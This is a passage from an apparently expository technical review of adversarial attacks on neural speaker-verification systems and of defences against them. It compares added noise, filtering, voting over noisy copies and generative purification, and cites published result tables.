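# Defending speaker verification against adversarial attacks, and the case for protecting speech recognition with it

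## How speaker verification works and how adversarial audio defeats it

Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. It differs from speech recognition, which turns speech into text. Speaker verification is a form of biometric authentication, like fingerprint scanning, and is used for tasks such as unlocking phones, approving bank transactions and controlling smart homes. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood et al., 2025) traces its development from the hand-designed acoustic measurements of the mid-20th century to the deep neural networks of the past decade, which made it much more accurate.

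In both tasks, a small computed change to a recording, often too faint for a listener to notice, can make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers first found this effect in image classifiers and then, in 2015, in speech recognition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful attack of this kind on speaker recognition to 2018. The most damaging error for a verifier is to accept an impostor as the account owner. In an adversarial impersonation, the impostor causes this error by submitting an altered recording.

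### From enrolment to decision

The user enrols by recording some speech before the first login. The verifier cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy in each window across a set of frequency bands. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) uses 80 bands and 25-millisecond windows, with a new window every 10 milliseconds, so three seconds of speech become roughly 300 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network then condenses the sequence, whatever its length, into one vector called the speaker embedding. The network is trained on thousands of speakers so that embeddings of the same person's speech are close together and embeddings of different people's speech are far apart. The service stores the embedding as the user's reference.

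The running example is ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network of this type. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack and then defend a version with 6.4 million parameters that produces embeddings of 512 numbers.

At login the user claims an identity and speaks again. The same network turns the new recording into a second embedding, and the verifier compares the two, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

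$$s = \frac{e_{\text{test}} \cdot e_{\text{enrol}}}{\|e_{\text{test}}\|\,\|e_{\text{enrol}}\|}$$

The score $s$ is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The verifier accepts if $s$ reaches a preset threshold $\tau$ and rejects otherwise, so an attacker only has to move $s$ across $\tau$.

A speaker identification system takes a recording with no claimed identity, scores it against everyone enrolled, and returns a name. A closed-set identifier always returns the highest scorer, so even a stranger is identified as someone enrolled. An open-set identifier returns the highest scorer only if that score reaches a threshold, and otherwise reports that the speaker is unknown. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) treat verification as the open-set task with exactly one person enrolled. The distinction matters when interpreting attack results,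 because an attack on a closed-set identifier only has to make the target speaker outscore the other enrolled speakers, while an attack on a verifier has to reach a threshold.

### Two errors and one threshold

A verifier can accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or turn away the real owner (a false rejection). Testers measure both on trials, each of which pairs an enrolled person with a test recording. In a target trial the recording comes from that person; in a non-target trial it comes from someone else. For any threshold $\tau$:

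$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \text{share of non-target trials with } s \ge \tau$$
$$\text{FRR}(\tau) = \text{share of target trials with } s < \tau$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. It measures how well the scores separate owners from impostors. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the EER point as one of the standard choices of threshold for a working system.

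The 2026 tests of ECAPA-TDNN use 2,000 target trials and 2,000 non-target trials from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. On unaltered recordings the EER is 1.25%, which means the verifier accepts the impostor in 25 of the non-target trials and rejects the true speaker in 25 of the target trials.

A high EER is a bad result for a verifier under attack, but in some neighbouring fields EER has the opposite interpretation. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets rules for a contest in which entrants build verifiers to recognise speakers from their anonymised speech. The attacker operates the verifier in this contest, so a lower EER means a stronger attack.

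### Computing the perturbation

A digital recording is a list of sample values, $x$. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the adversarial perturbation $\delta$, and submits the sum:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no sample may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the total energy of the change, so a few samples may change more if the rest change less. In 2026, Bai and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 30$ for their $\ell_\infty$ attacks, presumably on the integer scale of 16-bit audio, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. On that scale, the perturbation never exceeds about a thousandth of the largest possible amplitude.

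A perturbation's norm is a poor guide to what people hear, so papers also report the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation, expressed in decibels. At 30 dB, the speech has a thousand times the power of the perturbation. This ratio is still a proxy, and Lan and colleagues call listening tests the most direct measure. Chen and colleagues ran a listening test online, and people found it hard to tell the speakers of the original and altered recordings apart.

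How an attacker finds a $\delta$ that moves the score so far within such a tight bound depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model itself, including its architecture and parameters. A neural verifier is a chain of differentiable operations, so they can compute the gradient, which is how much the score would rise or fall for a tiny change in each sample. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once and shifts every sample by the same small amount, up or down, whichever moves the score the way the attacker wants. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the total change back within the bound whenever it exceeds it. MI-FGSM, a variant with momentum, carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Changing one sample has almost no effect on the score, but a second of audio at a typical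 rate has 16,000 samples, and the gradient shows which way to shift each one so that the effects add up.

A gradient attack also needs a target. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, make the strong assumption that the attacker knows both the model and the victim's enrolment recording. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, ask whether someone with full access to a system would still need crafted audio. The white-box figures are best read as a worst case. They are useful because a defence that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand weaker ones.

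In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters and works from its outputs or from a substitute model. (Grey-box usually means partial knowledge, for instance of the acoustic features but not of the parameters.) A query attack uses the outputs. FAKEBOB, which Chen and colleagues introduced, cannot compute the gradient, so it estimates it by submitting many slightly different versions of a recording and comparing the returned scores. It also has to estimate the threshold $\tau$, because the attack succeeds only if the score reaches it. Against the commercial system Talentedsoft, Chen and colleagues report success in every attempt, with fewer than 2,500 queries on average.

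The number of queries an attack needs varies widely with the task. Hwang and colleagues report that FAKEBOB needs 10,000 or more queries to attack verification, while their own attack succeeds in up to 91.65% of cases with 50. These figures are not directly comparable, because FAKEBOB must keep its audio close to a given source recording and the newer attack synthesises speech without that constraint. Both attacks work without any recording of the victim's voice but depend on the system returning scores.

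If a system hides its scores, an attacker can try a transfer attack, in which he computes the perturbation on a verifier he controls and submits the altered recording to the target system. This works only some of the time, because different networks respond to only some of the same perturbations. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 34% to 68% for altered recordings moved between systems with different designs, training data or settings, though Microsoft Azure's speaker verification was an exception. Louder perturbations transferred better. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tries to improve transfer by computing each perturbation against three verifiers at once, then tests it on a fourth. A change that fools several models should be less likely to rely on the quirks of one.

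### Replayed and cloned voices

Older and better-known attacks on speaker verification include playing back a recording of the victim, imitating the victim's voice, and using speech synthesis or voice conversion to produce new sentences in it. Das and colleagues distinguish these from adversarial attacks by what the attacker optimises. In the older attacks, the attacker tries to copy a voice faithfully and deceives the verifier as a by-product, whereas in an adversarial attack, the attacker optimises directly against the verifier or a substitute model.

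As a result, cloned voices and adversarial recordings leave different traces. A cloned voice sounds like the victim to people as well as to verifiers. In the 2019 fraud that Kamel and colleagues recount, a British energy executive sent €220,000 after hearing a clone of a chief executive's voice, with no verifier involved. An adversarial recording can be the impostor's own natural speech with faint noise added, and it still sounds like the impostor to a human listener. A countermeasure trained to detect artefacts of loudspeakers or synthesisers may therefore miss it.

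Attackers also add perturbations to synthetic speech so that it passes both the verifier and the synthetic-speech detector. The following chapters cover defences against the perturbation, whatever kind of recording it is added to.

### What the attacks do to an undefended verifier

Bai and colleagues ran MI-FGSM against four verifiers with no defence in place and varied the number of steps. The entries are EERs in percent:

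| Verifier | No attack | 5 steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25 | 12.90 | 26.70 | 46.40 | 69.35 | 77.75 | 81.20 |
| CAM++ | 0.85 | 11.00 | 23.80 | 41.80 | 65.20 | 75.95 | 80.35 |
| ResNet | 0.70 | 9.50 | 21.90 | 42.50 | 69.95 | 80.95 | 86.65 |
| SimAMResNet | 0.20 | 7.55 | 17.75 | 34.10 | 57.45 | 71.35 | 79.40 |

The 50-step result for ECAPA-TDNN, 69.35%, is the baseline for several defences in later chapters. The average signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 30 dB throughout. Accuracy on ordinary speech gave little protection. SimAMResNet makes a sixth as many errors as ECAPA-TDNN on unaltered recordings, but 200 attack steps raise its error rate to almost the same level as ECAPA-TDNN's.

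An attack can push the error rate above 50%, which is worse than chance, if it is strong enough to make impostors generally score higher than owners. As Wu and colleagues explained in 2021, the attacker can raise the scores of non-target trials so that the system accepts impostors, and lower the scores of target trials so that it rejects owners.

In an invented example with four owner trials and four impostor trials, the owners score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 after the attack, and the impostors score 0.15, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.4, the verifier rejects three of the four owners and accepts three of the four impostors, so the EER is 75%. Reversing every decision would lower it to 25%. The scores still carry information that a coin toss would not, but impostors now tend to score higher than owners.

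An attacker can also push the error rate above 50% without altering the owners' recordings, by raising impostors' scores above those that real owners usually get. This also reverses the order of the scores. Bai and colleagues describe all their attacks as targeted impersonation but do not say how they treated the target trials, so the 69.35% cannot be split into impostors let in by the attack and owners locked out by it.

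The larger problem is that the EER's threshold is chosen after the attack. To compute the EER under attack, the tester sets $\tau$ where the two error rates are equal on the attacked recordings, whereas a bank has to set its threshold in advance, on genuine speech. The 69.35% EER therefore measures how badly the attack disrupts the ranking of the scores, not the chance that an impostor gets into an account.

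Wu and colleagues measured both quantities on the same systems, and the gap is large enough to change the verdict. They attacked two older verifiers with an iterated form of FGSM:

| Verifier | EER, no attack | EER under attack | Impostors accepted at the fixed threshold | Owners rejected at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 5.93% | 72.59% | 66.21% | 78.98% |
| r-vector | 8.39% | 65.89% | 76.44% | 59.20% |

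Judged by EER, the x-vector system came off worse. Judged by the impostors it let in, the r-vector system did. (The attacker had a larger perturbation budget against the x-vector system, so the table does not rank the two designs. It does show the two measures disagreeing.)

At a fixed threshold, false acceptance is a better indicator of adversarial weakness than false rejection. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) explains that random noise alone can stop a verifier from recognising its owner, so a rise in false rejections need not reflect a well-designed attack. Getting a stranger accepted is harder, and it is what someone trying to break in would want.

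The natural measure for impersonation is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal at the system's fixed threshold. Bai and colleagues report that FAKEBOB succeeded in 76.6% of trials against the undefended ECAPA-TDNN. Its perturbations were louder than those in the white-box attacks, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 24.95 dB, which means the speech had roughly 300 times the power of the noise. Comparing 76.6% with 69.35% doesn't show that the black-box attack is stronger, because the measures and the loudness both differ. The success rate also depends on the threshold, and a stricter one would lower it but turn away more customers.

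The same tests also measured the minimum detection cost (minDCF), which indicates whether a stricter threshold would help. It is the lowest weighted sum of the two error rates that any threshold can achieve, with weights that reflect how common and how serious each error is. By convention, a value of 1 is the score for giving everyone the same answer. ECAPA-TDNN scored 0.101 on untouched recordings and 1.000 after only ten steps of MI-FGSM, when its EER was still 26.70%. At that point, no threshold did better under those weights than refusing every user.

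Baseline EERs under attack also differ between papers. In 2023, Bai and colleagues reported an EER of 98.998% for an ECAPA-TDNN verifier under 100 steps of PGD. The 2026 paper reports 81.70% for the same network design under 100 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD, with different trials and attack settings. If a defence lowers the EER to 5%, that result has to be judged against the attack used in the same paper.

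### Where a defence can act

A recording goes through several stages between the microphone and the decision, and a defender can intervene at each one. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2023) sort the published defenses into purification, detection and model enhancement in *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification*.

Purification processes every recording before the verifier scores it, to remove or mask any adversarial perturbation. It can add noise, filter the audio or rebuild the speech with a generative model. The verifier itself doesn't change. The drawback is that purification also alters the recordings of honest users.

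Detection adds a separate check before the verifier to decide whether someone has altered the recording. If so, the system refuses it. This also burdens honest users, because every detector flags some unaltered recordings.

Model enhancement changes the verifier, most often by training it on adversarial recordings so that small perturbations move its score less. This adds no processing step at login, but someone has to retrain each model, and the training examples come from particular attacks that a real attacker may not use.

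The fourth place is the system around the verifier. Query attacks use the verifier's scores, and Hwang and colleagues point out that many services send these to the client even when the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected". A service that withholds scores and limits attempts takes away most of what FAKEBOB needs. But Hwang and colleagues also list an attack that uses only the accept-or-reject decision, though it takes 10,000 queries or more, and a transfer attack may need only one submission.

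Three measurements are commonly used to judge the drawbacks of these defences. The EER on genuine speech shows how often the system wrongly rejects honest users. The real-time factor is the processing time divided by the length of the recording, so a factor of 0.05 means half a second for ten seconds of speech. The word error rate (WER), used when a system also needs to transcribe speech, is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. When Bai and colleagues had the speech recogniser Whisper transcribe the recordings that had pushed ECAPA-TDNN to 69.35%, the WER against the clean versions was 4.69%. That attack changed the apparent speaker but left the words nearly intact, though a dual-task attack uses one perturbation to target both the speaker's identity and the words.

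The last condition is what the attacker knows about the defence. All the attacks above were computed against a verifier with no defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start. Lan and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who know nothing about the defence as the minimum requirement for a feasible defence.

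## Adding noise, filtering and voting

The simplest purifiers apply a fixed, untrained operation to every incoming recording. The 2023 overview by Wu and colleagues groups them by how they treat the perturbation. Some mask it with random noise, some estimate it and subtract it, and others smooth it out or discard it as redundant detail. Adding random noise is the easiest of these methods to build and the most effective against an attacker who does not expect it.

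### Why random noise undoes a computed perturbation

The 2026 attacks may change each sample by at most 30 units, about 0.0009 of full scale. A noise defence adds to each sample a random number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At a standard deviation σ of 0.01 of full scale, a typical draw is around 328 units, about eleven times the attacker's limit, so the noise has at least 119 times the power of the perturbation.

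It may seem odd that the louder change does less harm. Take three seconds of speech, or 48,000 samples, and suppose that a change of one unit in any sample moves the score by the same small amount $g$, up or down. The attacker's signs make the effects add up, while random signs mostly cancel and their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of samples:

$$\text{computed: } 48{,}000 \times 30\,g = 1{,}440{,}000\,g \qquad\quad \text{random: } \sqrt{48{,}000} \times 328\,g \approx 72{,}000\,g$$

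The noise is eleven times larger per sample than the perturbation but moves the score a twentieth as far, so a verifier can tolerate it. This does not explain why the noise stops the attack. If the score were a simple sum, adding noise would leave the attacker's gain from the perturbation intact.

The gain disappears because the verifier is not linear. Its input is the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and a logarithm magnifies small changes to small quantities. If the speech in a quiet band has a power of 100 and the perturbation adds 900, the band rises by 10 dB, which is a large change. If the band already contains noise with a power of 107,500, the same perturbation raises it by about 0.04 dB. The later layers probably add to the effect, since the attacker computed each sign for one exact recording and the noise changes that recording.

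The noise also drowns out any of the speaker's own voice in that quiet band. A verifier can tolerate this loss because a speaker's identity is spread over the whole utterance and the strongest parts of the speech stay well above the noise. When Bai and colleagues added noise at 0.01 to attacked recordings, the speech still had roughly 17 times the power of everything added to it.

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) say the defence's main requirement is that the network can cope with noisy speech. Their x-vector network already met this requirement in part because its training data included real background noise and reverberation. They then fine-tuned every layer on speech with added Gaussian noise.

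### Removing noise against adding it

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared adding noise with removing it. Removal might be expected to work better, because a perturbation looks much like faint white noise. The paper's noise remover generates a sample of Gaussian noise, measures its strength at each frequency, subtracts those values from the recording and converts the result back to audio.

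Chang and colleagues tested both on two designs that predate neural embeddings. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the statistical distribution of a speaker's sounds, and an i-vector system condenses such a description into a vector. The attack was FAKEBOB, with a limit of 0.002 of full scale (about 66 units) and at most 1,000 iterations. It queried the system with the defence switched on, so the scores it used already included the defence's effect. Two people took turns as the enrolled user, and FAKEBOB attacked with 20 recordings from four other speakers. Because random noise can change the system's decision from one submission to the next, they submitted each recording 100 times and averaged the results.

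These are the GMM results at σ = 0.002, averaged over the two users:

| | No defence | Denoising | Adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER on genuine speech | 1.05% | 2.95% | 1.92% |
| Time to check 200 recordings | 18 s | 30 s | 20 s |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 56% | 5.2% |
| Average attack iterations | 23 | 23 | 605 |

Adding noise affected honest users less than denoising on both counts and was far more effective. It also made FAKEBOB about 25 times slower, increasing the time per recording from under three minutes to over an hour. On the i-vector system, tested with one user, the attack's success rate fell to 40.5% with denoising and to 1.0% with added noise.

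The iteration counts suggest that fresh noise on every query slows FAKEBOB by making the score comparisons it uses to estimate the gradient less reliable. The noise remover subtracts nearly the same thing each time, so the attack converges as fast as before.

The 56% may have little to do with denoising removing the perturbation. In this version, FAKEBOB stops as soon as one score reaches the threshold, so any small random change in the score of a recording that barely passes will push it below the threshold about half the time. Denoising would probably be much less effective against an attacker who continued until the score was well above the threshold.

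Randomness also means that a rejected recording may be accepted if the attacker submits it again. If a recording is accepted on 5.2% of submissions, it has about a two in three chance of being accepted at least once in 20 attempts. A service that relies on added noise therefore also needs to limit failed logins.

Chang and colleagues recommended the noise plug-in for any speaker verification system. Their evidence was thin for that: two enrolled users, older verifiers and one black-box attack. The 2026 tests on ECAPA-TDNN applied the method to a modern network and to white-box attacks, with louder noise:

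| Noise σ | In 16-bit units | EER, genuine speech | EER, 50-step MI-FGSM | FAKEBOB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.25% | 69.35% | 76.60% |
| 0.005 | 164 | 2.20% | 4.75% | 4.07% |
| 0.01 | 328 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 3.13% |
| 0.02 | 655 | 4.35% | 5.30% | 2.53% |

The white-box attacks in this table targeted the verifier without the noise defence, so the attacker did not know about the noise. Under these attacks the old method works very well, matching a diffusion model that takes about eight times as long. Raising the noise level from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the EER under attack worse. At 0.02, most of the remaining errors come from the noise itself, since the verifier makes nearly as many on genuine speech.

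The noise also causes more errors for honest users. At a noise level of 0.01, the error rate on genuine speech rises to 2.4 times what it was, from 25 mistaken rejections in 2,000 target trials to 59. The recordings also sound worse. A model that predicts listeners' ratings gave clean speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, 4.18 before the noise was added and 2.00 after. Whisper could still transcribe that speech, with a WER of 3.20% with noise and 3.88% without, but on the attacked VoxCeleb recordings the noise raised the WER from 4.69% to 8.49%.

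### Filters, quantisation and compression

Smoothing filters replace each sample with the average or median of the samples around it, which flattens rapid fluctuations. A low-pass filter removes everything above a chosen frequency, on the assumption that the perturbation is at higher frequencies than the voice.

Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a step $q$. With $q = 512$, a sample of 1,000 becomes 1,024. If an attacker raises that sample to 1,060, it still rounds to 1,024, so the perturbation is removed. But near a rounding boundary, quantisation can enlarge a perturbation. For example, 1,270 rounds down to 1,024 and 1,300 rounds up to 1,536, so a change of 30 becomes a change of 512. Quantisation therefore removes some of the perturbation and distorts the rest. It also sets every sample with magnitude below 256 to zero.

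Lossy compression, as in MP3 or a telephone codec, discards detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, so it may also remove an adversarial perturbation that people cannot hear.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, compared these operations under the same attacks. Their system was a closed-set identifier with ten enrolled speakers, and an attack succeeded if the system gave any wrong name, so the figures are not acceptance rates for impostors. The attacker could change each sample by up to 66 units and did not know about the defence. The table gives the share of recordings that the system named correctly:

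| Operation | Setting | Genuine speech | One-step FGSM | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Added noise | Speech at 40 times its power | 89.2% | 82.9% | 76.6% |
| Quantisation | Multiples of 512 | 86.8% | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| Median smoothing | 7 samples | 83.9% | 65.6% | 18.3% |
| Average smoothing | 17 samples | 98.1% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | Passes up to 4 kHz | 96.9% | 59.8% | 0% |
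| Opus codec | 8 kbit/s | 88.6% | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| AMR codec | 6.6 kbit/s | 96.8% | 67.4% | 8.1% |
| MP3 | Variable bit rate | 99.6% | 48.0% | 0% |

The operations that affected genuine speech least gave no protection against the stronger attack. Variable-rate MP3 allocates bits to preserve quality, which also preserves the perturbation. The low-pass result shows that the part of the perturbation below about 4 kHz, in the same range as the voice, was enough to defeat the system.

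Noise and quantisation did best. Both work by making a larger and less predictable change than the attacker did. For example, rounding to multiples of 512 introduces errors of up to 256 units, about four times the attacker's limit.

Filters did no better on a verifier. In *Voting for the right answer*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fixed the threshold in advance and attacked with five steps of an iterated FGSM, changing each sample by at most 5 units. The undefended verifier accepted 71.83% of the impostors. A Gaussian filter (an average that gives more weight to the nearest samples) reduced that to 56.86%, and a plain average reduced it to 59.66%.

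The median filter cut it to 6.30%, but also raised the share of owners rejected when there was no attack from 2.56% to 19.55%. The filter distorted the speech so much that scores fell for impostors and owners alike, and the verifier rejected more of both.

In 2018, before either study, Yang, Li and colleagues showed in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* that an attacker who knows a speech recognition system uses quantisation, smoothing or downsampling can compute a perturbation that survives the operation.

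### Voting over noisy copies

One noisy copy gives one noisy score, and a borderline user may pass or fail by luck. The voting defence of Wu and colleagues reduces that element of chance by scoring many copies. It starts from the idea that recordings which fool a verifier occupy small "blind spots" in the space of possible recordings, so most of the neighbours of an adversarial recording should lie outside. At each login the system does the following:

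1. It makes $K$ copies of the submitted recording and adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each.
2. It scores the original and every copy against the enrolled voice, which gives $K+1$ scores.
3. It averages the scores and accepts the user if the average exceeds the usual threshold:

$$s^{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} s^k$$

Despite the name, nobody counts votes for and against.

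The defence needs no training and no knowledge of the attack, but it adds computing time because each login requires $K+1$ verifications. Wu and colleagues used 50 copies in their main tests, or 51 verifications per login, and found that the benefit levelled off at around ten copies, or 11 verifications. Bai and colleagues measured a real-time factor of 0.006 for one noisy pass through ECAPA-TDNN on a data-centre graphics card. Eleven passes in a row would come to 0.066, or two thirds of a second for ten seconds of speech. That delay is tolerable on a server, but the same work may take too long on a door lock.

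How well voting works depends on how large the noise is compared with the perturbation. Sorting the 50-copy results by that ratio brings out the pattern:

| σ divided by the attacker's limit | Impostors accepted, limit of 5 units | Impostors accepted, limit of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.83% | 89.38% |
| 3 | 27.55% | 29.66% |
| 6 | 10.62% | 9.43% |
| 12 | 4.63% | 3.60% |

Doubling the perturbation makes little difference if the noise doubles too. But the attacker chooses the perturbation, and the added noise also affects honest users. To keep the ratio of noise to perturbation at 12 when the perturbation limit goes from 5 to 10 units, the defender has to raise σ from 60 to 120, which increases the share of genuine owners rejected with no attack under way from 4.95% to 8.12%. Without the defence, that share is 2.56%. Against the 30-unit attacks of 2026, the same ratio would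 require a σ of 360, three times the highest value Wu and colleagues tried.

Their verifier may not have been the best candidate for the method, since they trained it without data augmentation, which often adds noise to the training speech. ECAPA-TDNN withstood noise almost that strong in the 2026 tests, with an EER of 2.95%, so more protection is probably possible with a network that handles noise better. But those tests used a single noisy copy, so they do not show how much voting would have added.

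Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the voting and computes each step of the attack through all the copies. This also multiplies the attacker's work by $K+1$, and the researchers had enough computing power for only five copies. The share of impostors accepted rose from 10.66% to 13.29%, and running the attack for more than ten steps gained little. They took this as evidence that randomness hides the gradient from the attacker.

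The test was small, and they wrote in their conclusion that they were not familiar with adaptive attacks at the time. Later work has not supported the broader hope. Chen and colleagues found that a white-box attacker can get past added noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They also found that the noise still hampers query attacks, which agrees with the slowdown Chang and colleagues measured.

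## Rebuilding the speech before it is scored

Added noise stops an attacker who does not expect it, but it also makes honest users harder to verify and their speech unpleasant to hear. Other purifiers use a model trained on large amounts of natural speech to generate a new recording that closely matches the submitted one and resembles the training data. The reasoning is that natural speech fills only a tiny part of the space of possible recordings, and a perturbation moves a recording slightly outside that part. The nearest natural recording should therefore keep the voice and lose the perturbation.

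But a voice also depends on fine detail, so the more closely a model copies its input, the more it keeps of both the voice and the perturbation. Most purifiers of this kind have had to compromise between preserving the voice and removing the perturbation.

### Autoencoders, GANs and vocoders

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues tried three generative models as purifiers, including a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the spectrogram (the table of band energies over time) into a smaller set of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the spectrogram from them. The compressed form can hold only the most important features of the speech, so a small perturbation should be lost.

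Another was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a random vector $z$ into a spectrogram, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated spectrograms from real ones. Defense-GAN, a method from image classification, keeps only the generator and searches for the vector whose output comes closest to the submitted spectrogram $x$:

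$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

It then replaces $x$ with $G(z^*)$. The search is slow because it takes many gradient steps from several random starting points and restarts for every block of 80 windows. The generated spectrograms were also too smooth, and accuracy on genuine speech fell to 72% when they made up three quarters of the output. The researchers settled on an equal blend of the generated and submitted spectrograms, which leaves about half of the perturbation in place.

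The last was a vocoder, which turns a spectrogram back into a waveform and is usually the final stage of a speech synthesiser. Joshi and colleagues used Parallel WaveGAN, which does this in a single pass. A vocoder works from the same kind of band energies that the verifier measures, so a perfect one would reproduce the perturbation along with the speech, and any protection has to come from the vocoder's errors.

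The main tests used closed-set identification among 40 speakers, and the attackers knew about the defence. Some had only an approximation of the purifier's gradient, while others had the purifier itself and could compute the gradient exactly. They attacked with an iterated FGSM that could change each sample by up to 33 or 328 units. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the system still named correctly:

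| Defence | Genuine speech | 33 units, approximate gradient | 33 units, exact gradient | 328 units, approximate gradient | 328 units, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | – | 2.3 | – | 0.0 |
| Defense-GAN | 95.9 | 23.6 | – | 2.8 | – |
| Autoencoder | 98.9 | 67.2 | 35.3 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Vocoder | 99.5 | 99.7 | 36.4 | 99.5 | 0.8 |
| Added noise, σ = 0.2 | 98.0 | – | 97.8 | – | 97.7 |

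The vocoder looked almost perfect against attacks that used an approximate gradient, but it was useless at 328 units when the attack used the exact gradient. Its apparent strength therefore came mostly from making the gradient hard to estimate. Adding noise worked far better, though the network had extra training on noisy speech. The attack also apparently did not average the gradient over many noise draws, which is the known way to get around that defence.

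The vocoder's training data also mattered. When the attacker could change each sample by a tenth of full scale but had only the approximate gradient, accuracy was 64.4% with a public vocoder trained on the Arctic speech databases and 97.2% with one trained on the much more varied VoxCeleb2.

Verification proved harder to protect than identification. Joshi and colleagues tested verification only against attacks that used the exact gradient. The vocoder raised the EER on genuine speech from 2.20% to 3.08%, but under an attack limited to 3 units it cut the EER from 48.89% to 23.98%. At 33 units, close to the limit in the 2026 attacks, the EER was 50% with or without the vocoder. Adding noise at σ = 0.1 before the vocoder reduced that to 27.89%, but it also raised the EER on genuine speech to 21.29%, so most of the remaining errors came from the defence itself.

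### A cascade of self-supervised models

*Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a general speech model called TERA. The training procedure alters blocks of seven consecutive windows (70 milliseconds, about the length of one speech sound) and blocks of frequency channels, and TERA learns to reconstruct the original speech. This training is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no human labels, because the original recording is the right answer.

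A perturbation is also a kind of damage, so TERA should repair some of it without training on adversarial examples. A single pass left much of the attack in place, so Wu and colleagues chained copies of the model, each processing the previous one's output. They attacked an r-vector verifier with five steps of iterated FGSM. Ten copies of TERA cut the EER under attack from 66.02% to 22.94%, but raised the EER on genuine speech from 8.87% to 17.32%. Median, mean and Gaussian filters gave higher EERs than TERA on both attacked and genuine speech in the same test.

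Doubling the errors for honest users is a serious drawback, and the increase was even larger on a modern verifier, because blurring the input does more harm to an accurate system. When Bai and colleagues put TERA in front of ECAPA-TDNN in 2023, one copy of TERA raised the EER on genuine speech from 0.83% to 20.89%, and nine copies raised it to 35.82%.

Wu and colleagues suggested retraining the verifier on rebuilt speech. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, this step had raised accuracy on genuine speech from about 91% to 99% with the autoencoder. However, retraining removes the main convenience of purification, which is that the verifier doesn't have to change.

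They also simulated an attacker who knows how the defender trained TERA but does not have the model. This attacker trains a substitute the same way and computes the perturbation through it. The EER was 54.55% without TERA, 53.68% with one copy and 40.69% with three. The paper counts this as a successful defence, but a verifier with a 40% error rate is not much better than guessing.

### Diffusion models

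A diffusion model learns to generate speech by learning to remove noise from it. It has a forward process, which adds Gaussian noise in many small steps, and a reverse process, which takes the noise out again. The amount added at step $i$ is $\beta_i$. Because Gaussian noise added in stages is still Gaussian, a single formula gives the result after $t$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

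Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh random number for each sample, with a standard deviation of 1. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0, so the speech fades until almost only noise is left.

For the reverse process, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ trains on recordings with known noise added and learns to predict that noise. Each reverse step subtracts part of the prediction, rescales the result and adds a smaller amount of new noise $z$:

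$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

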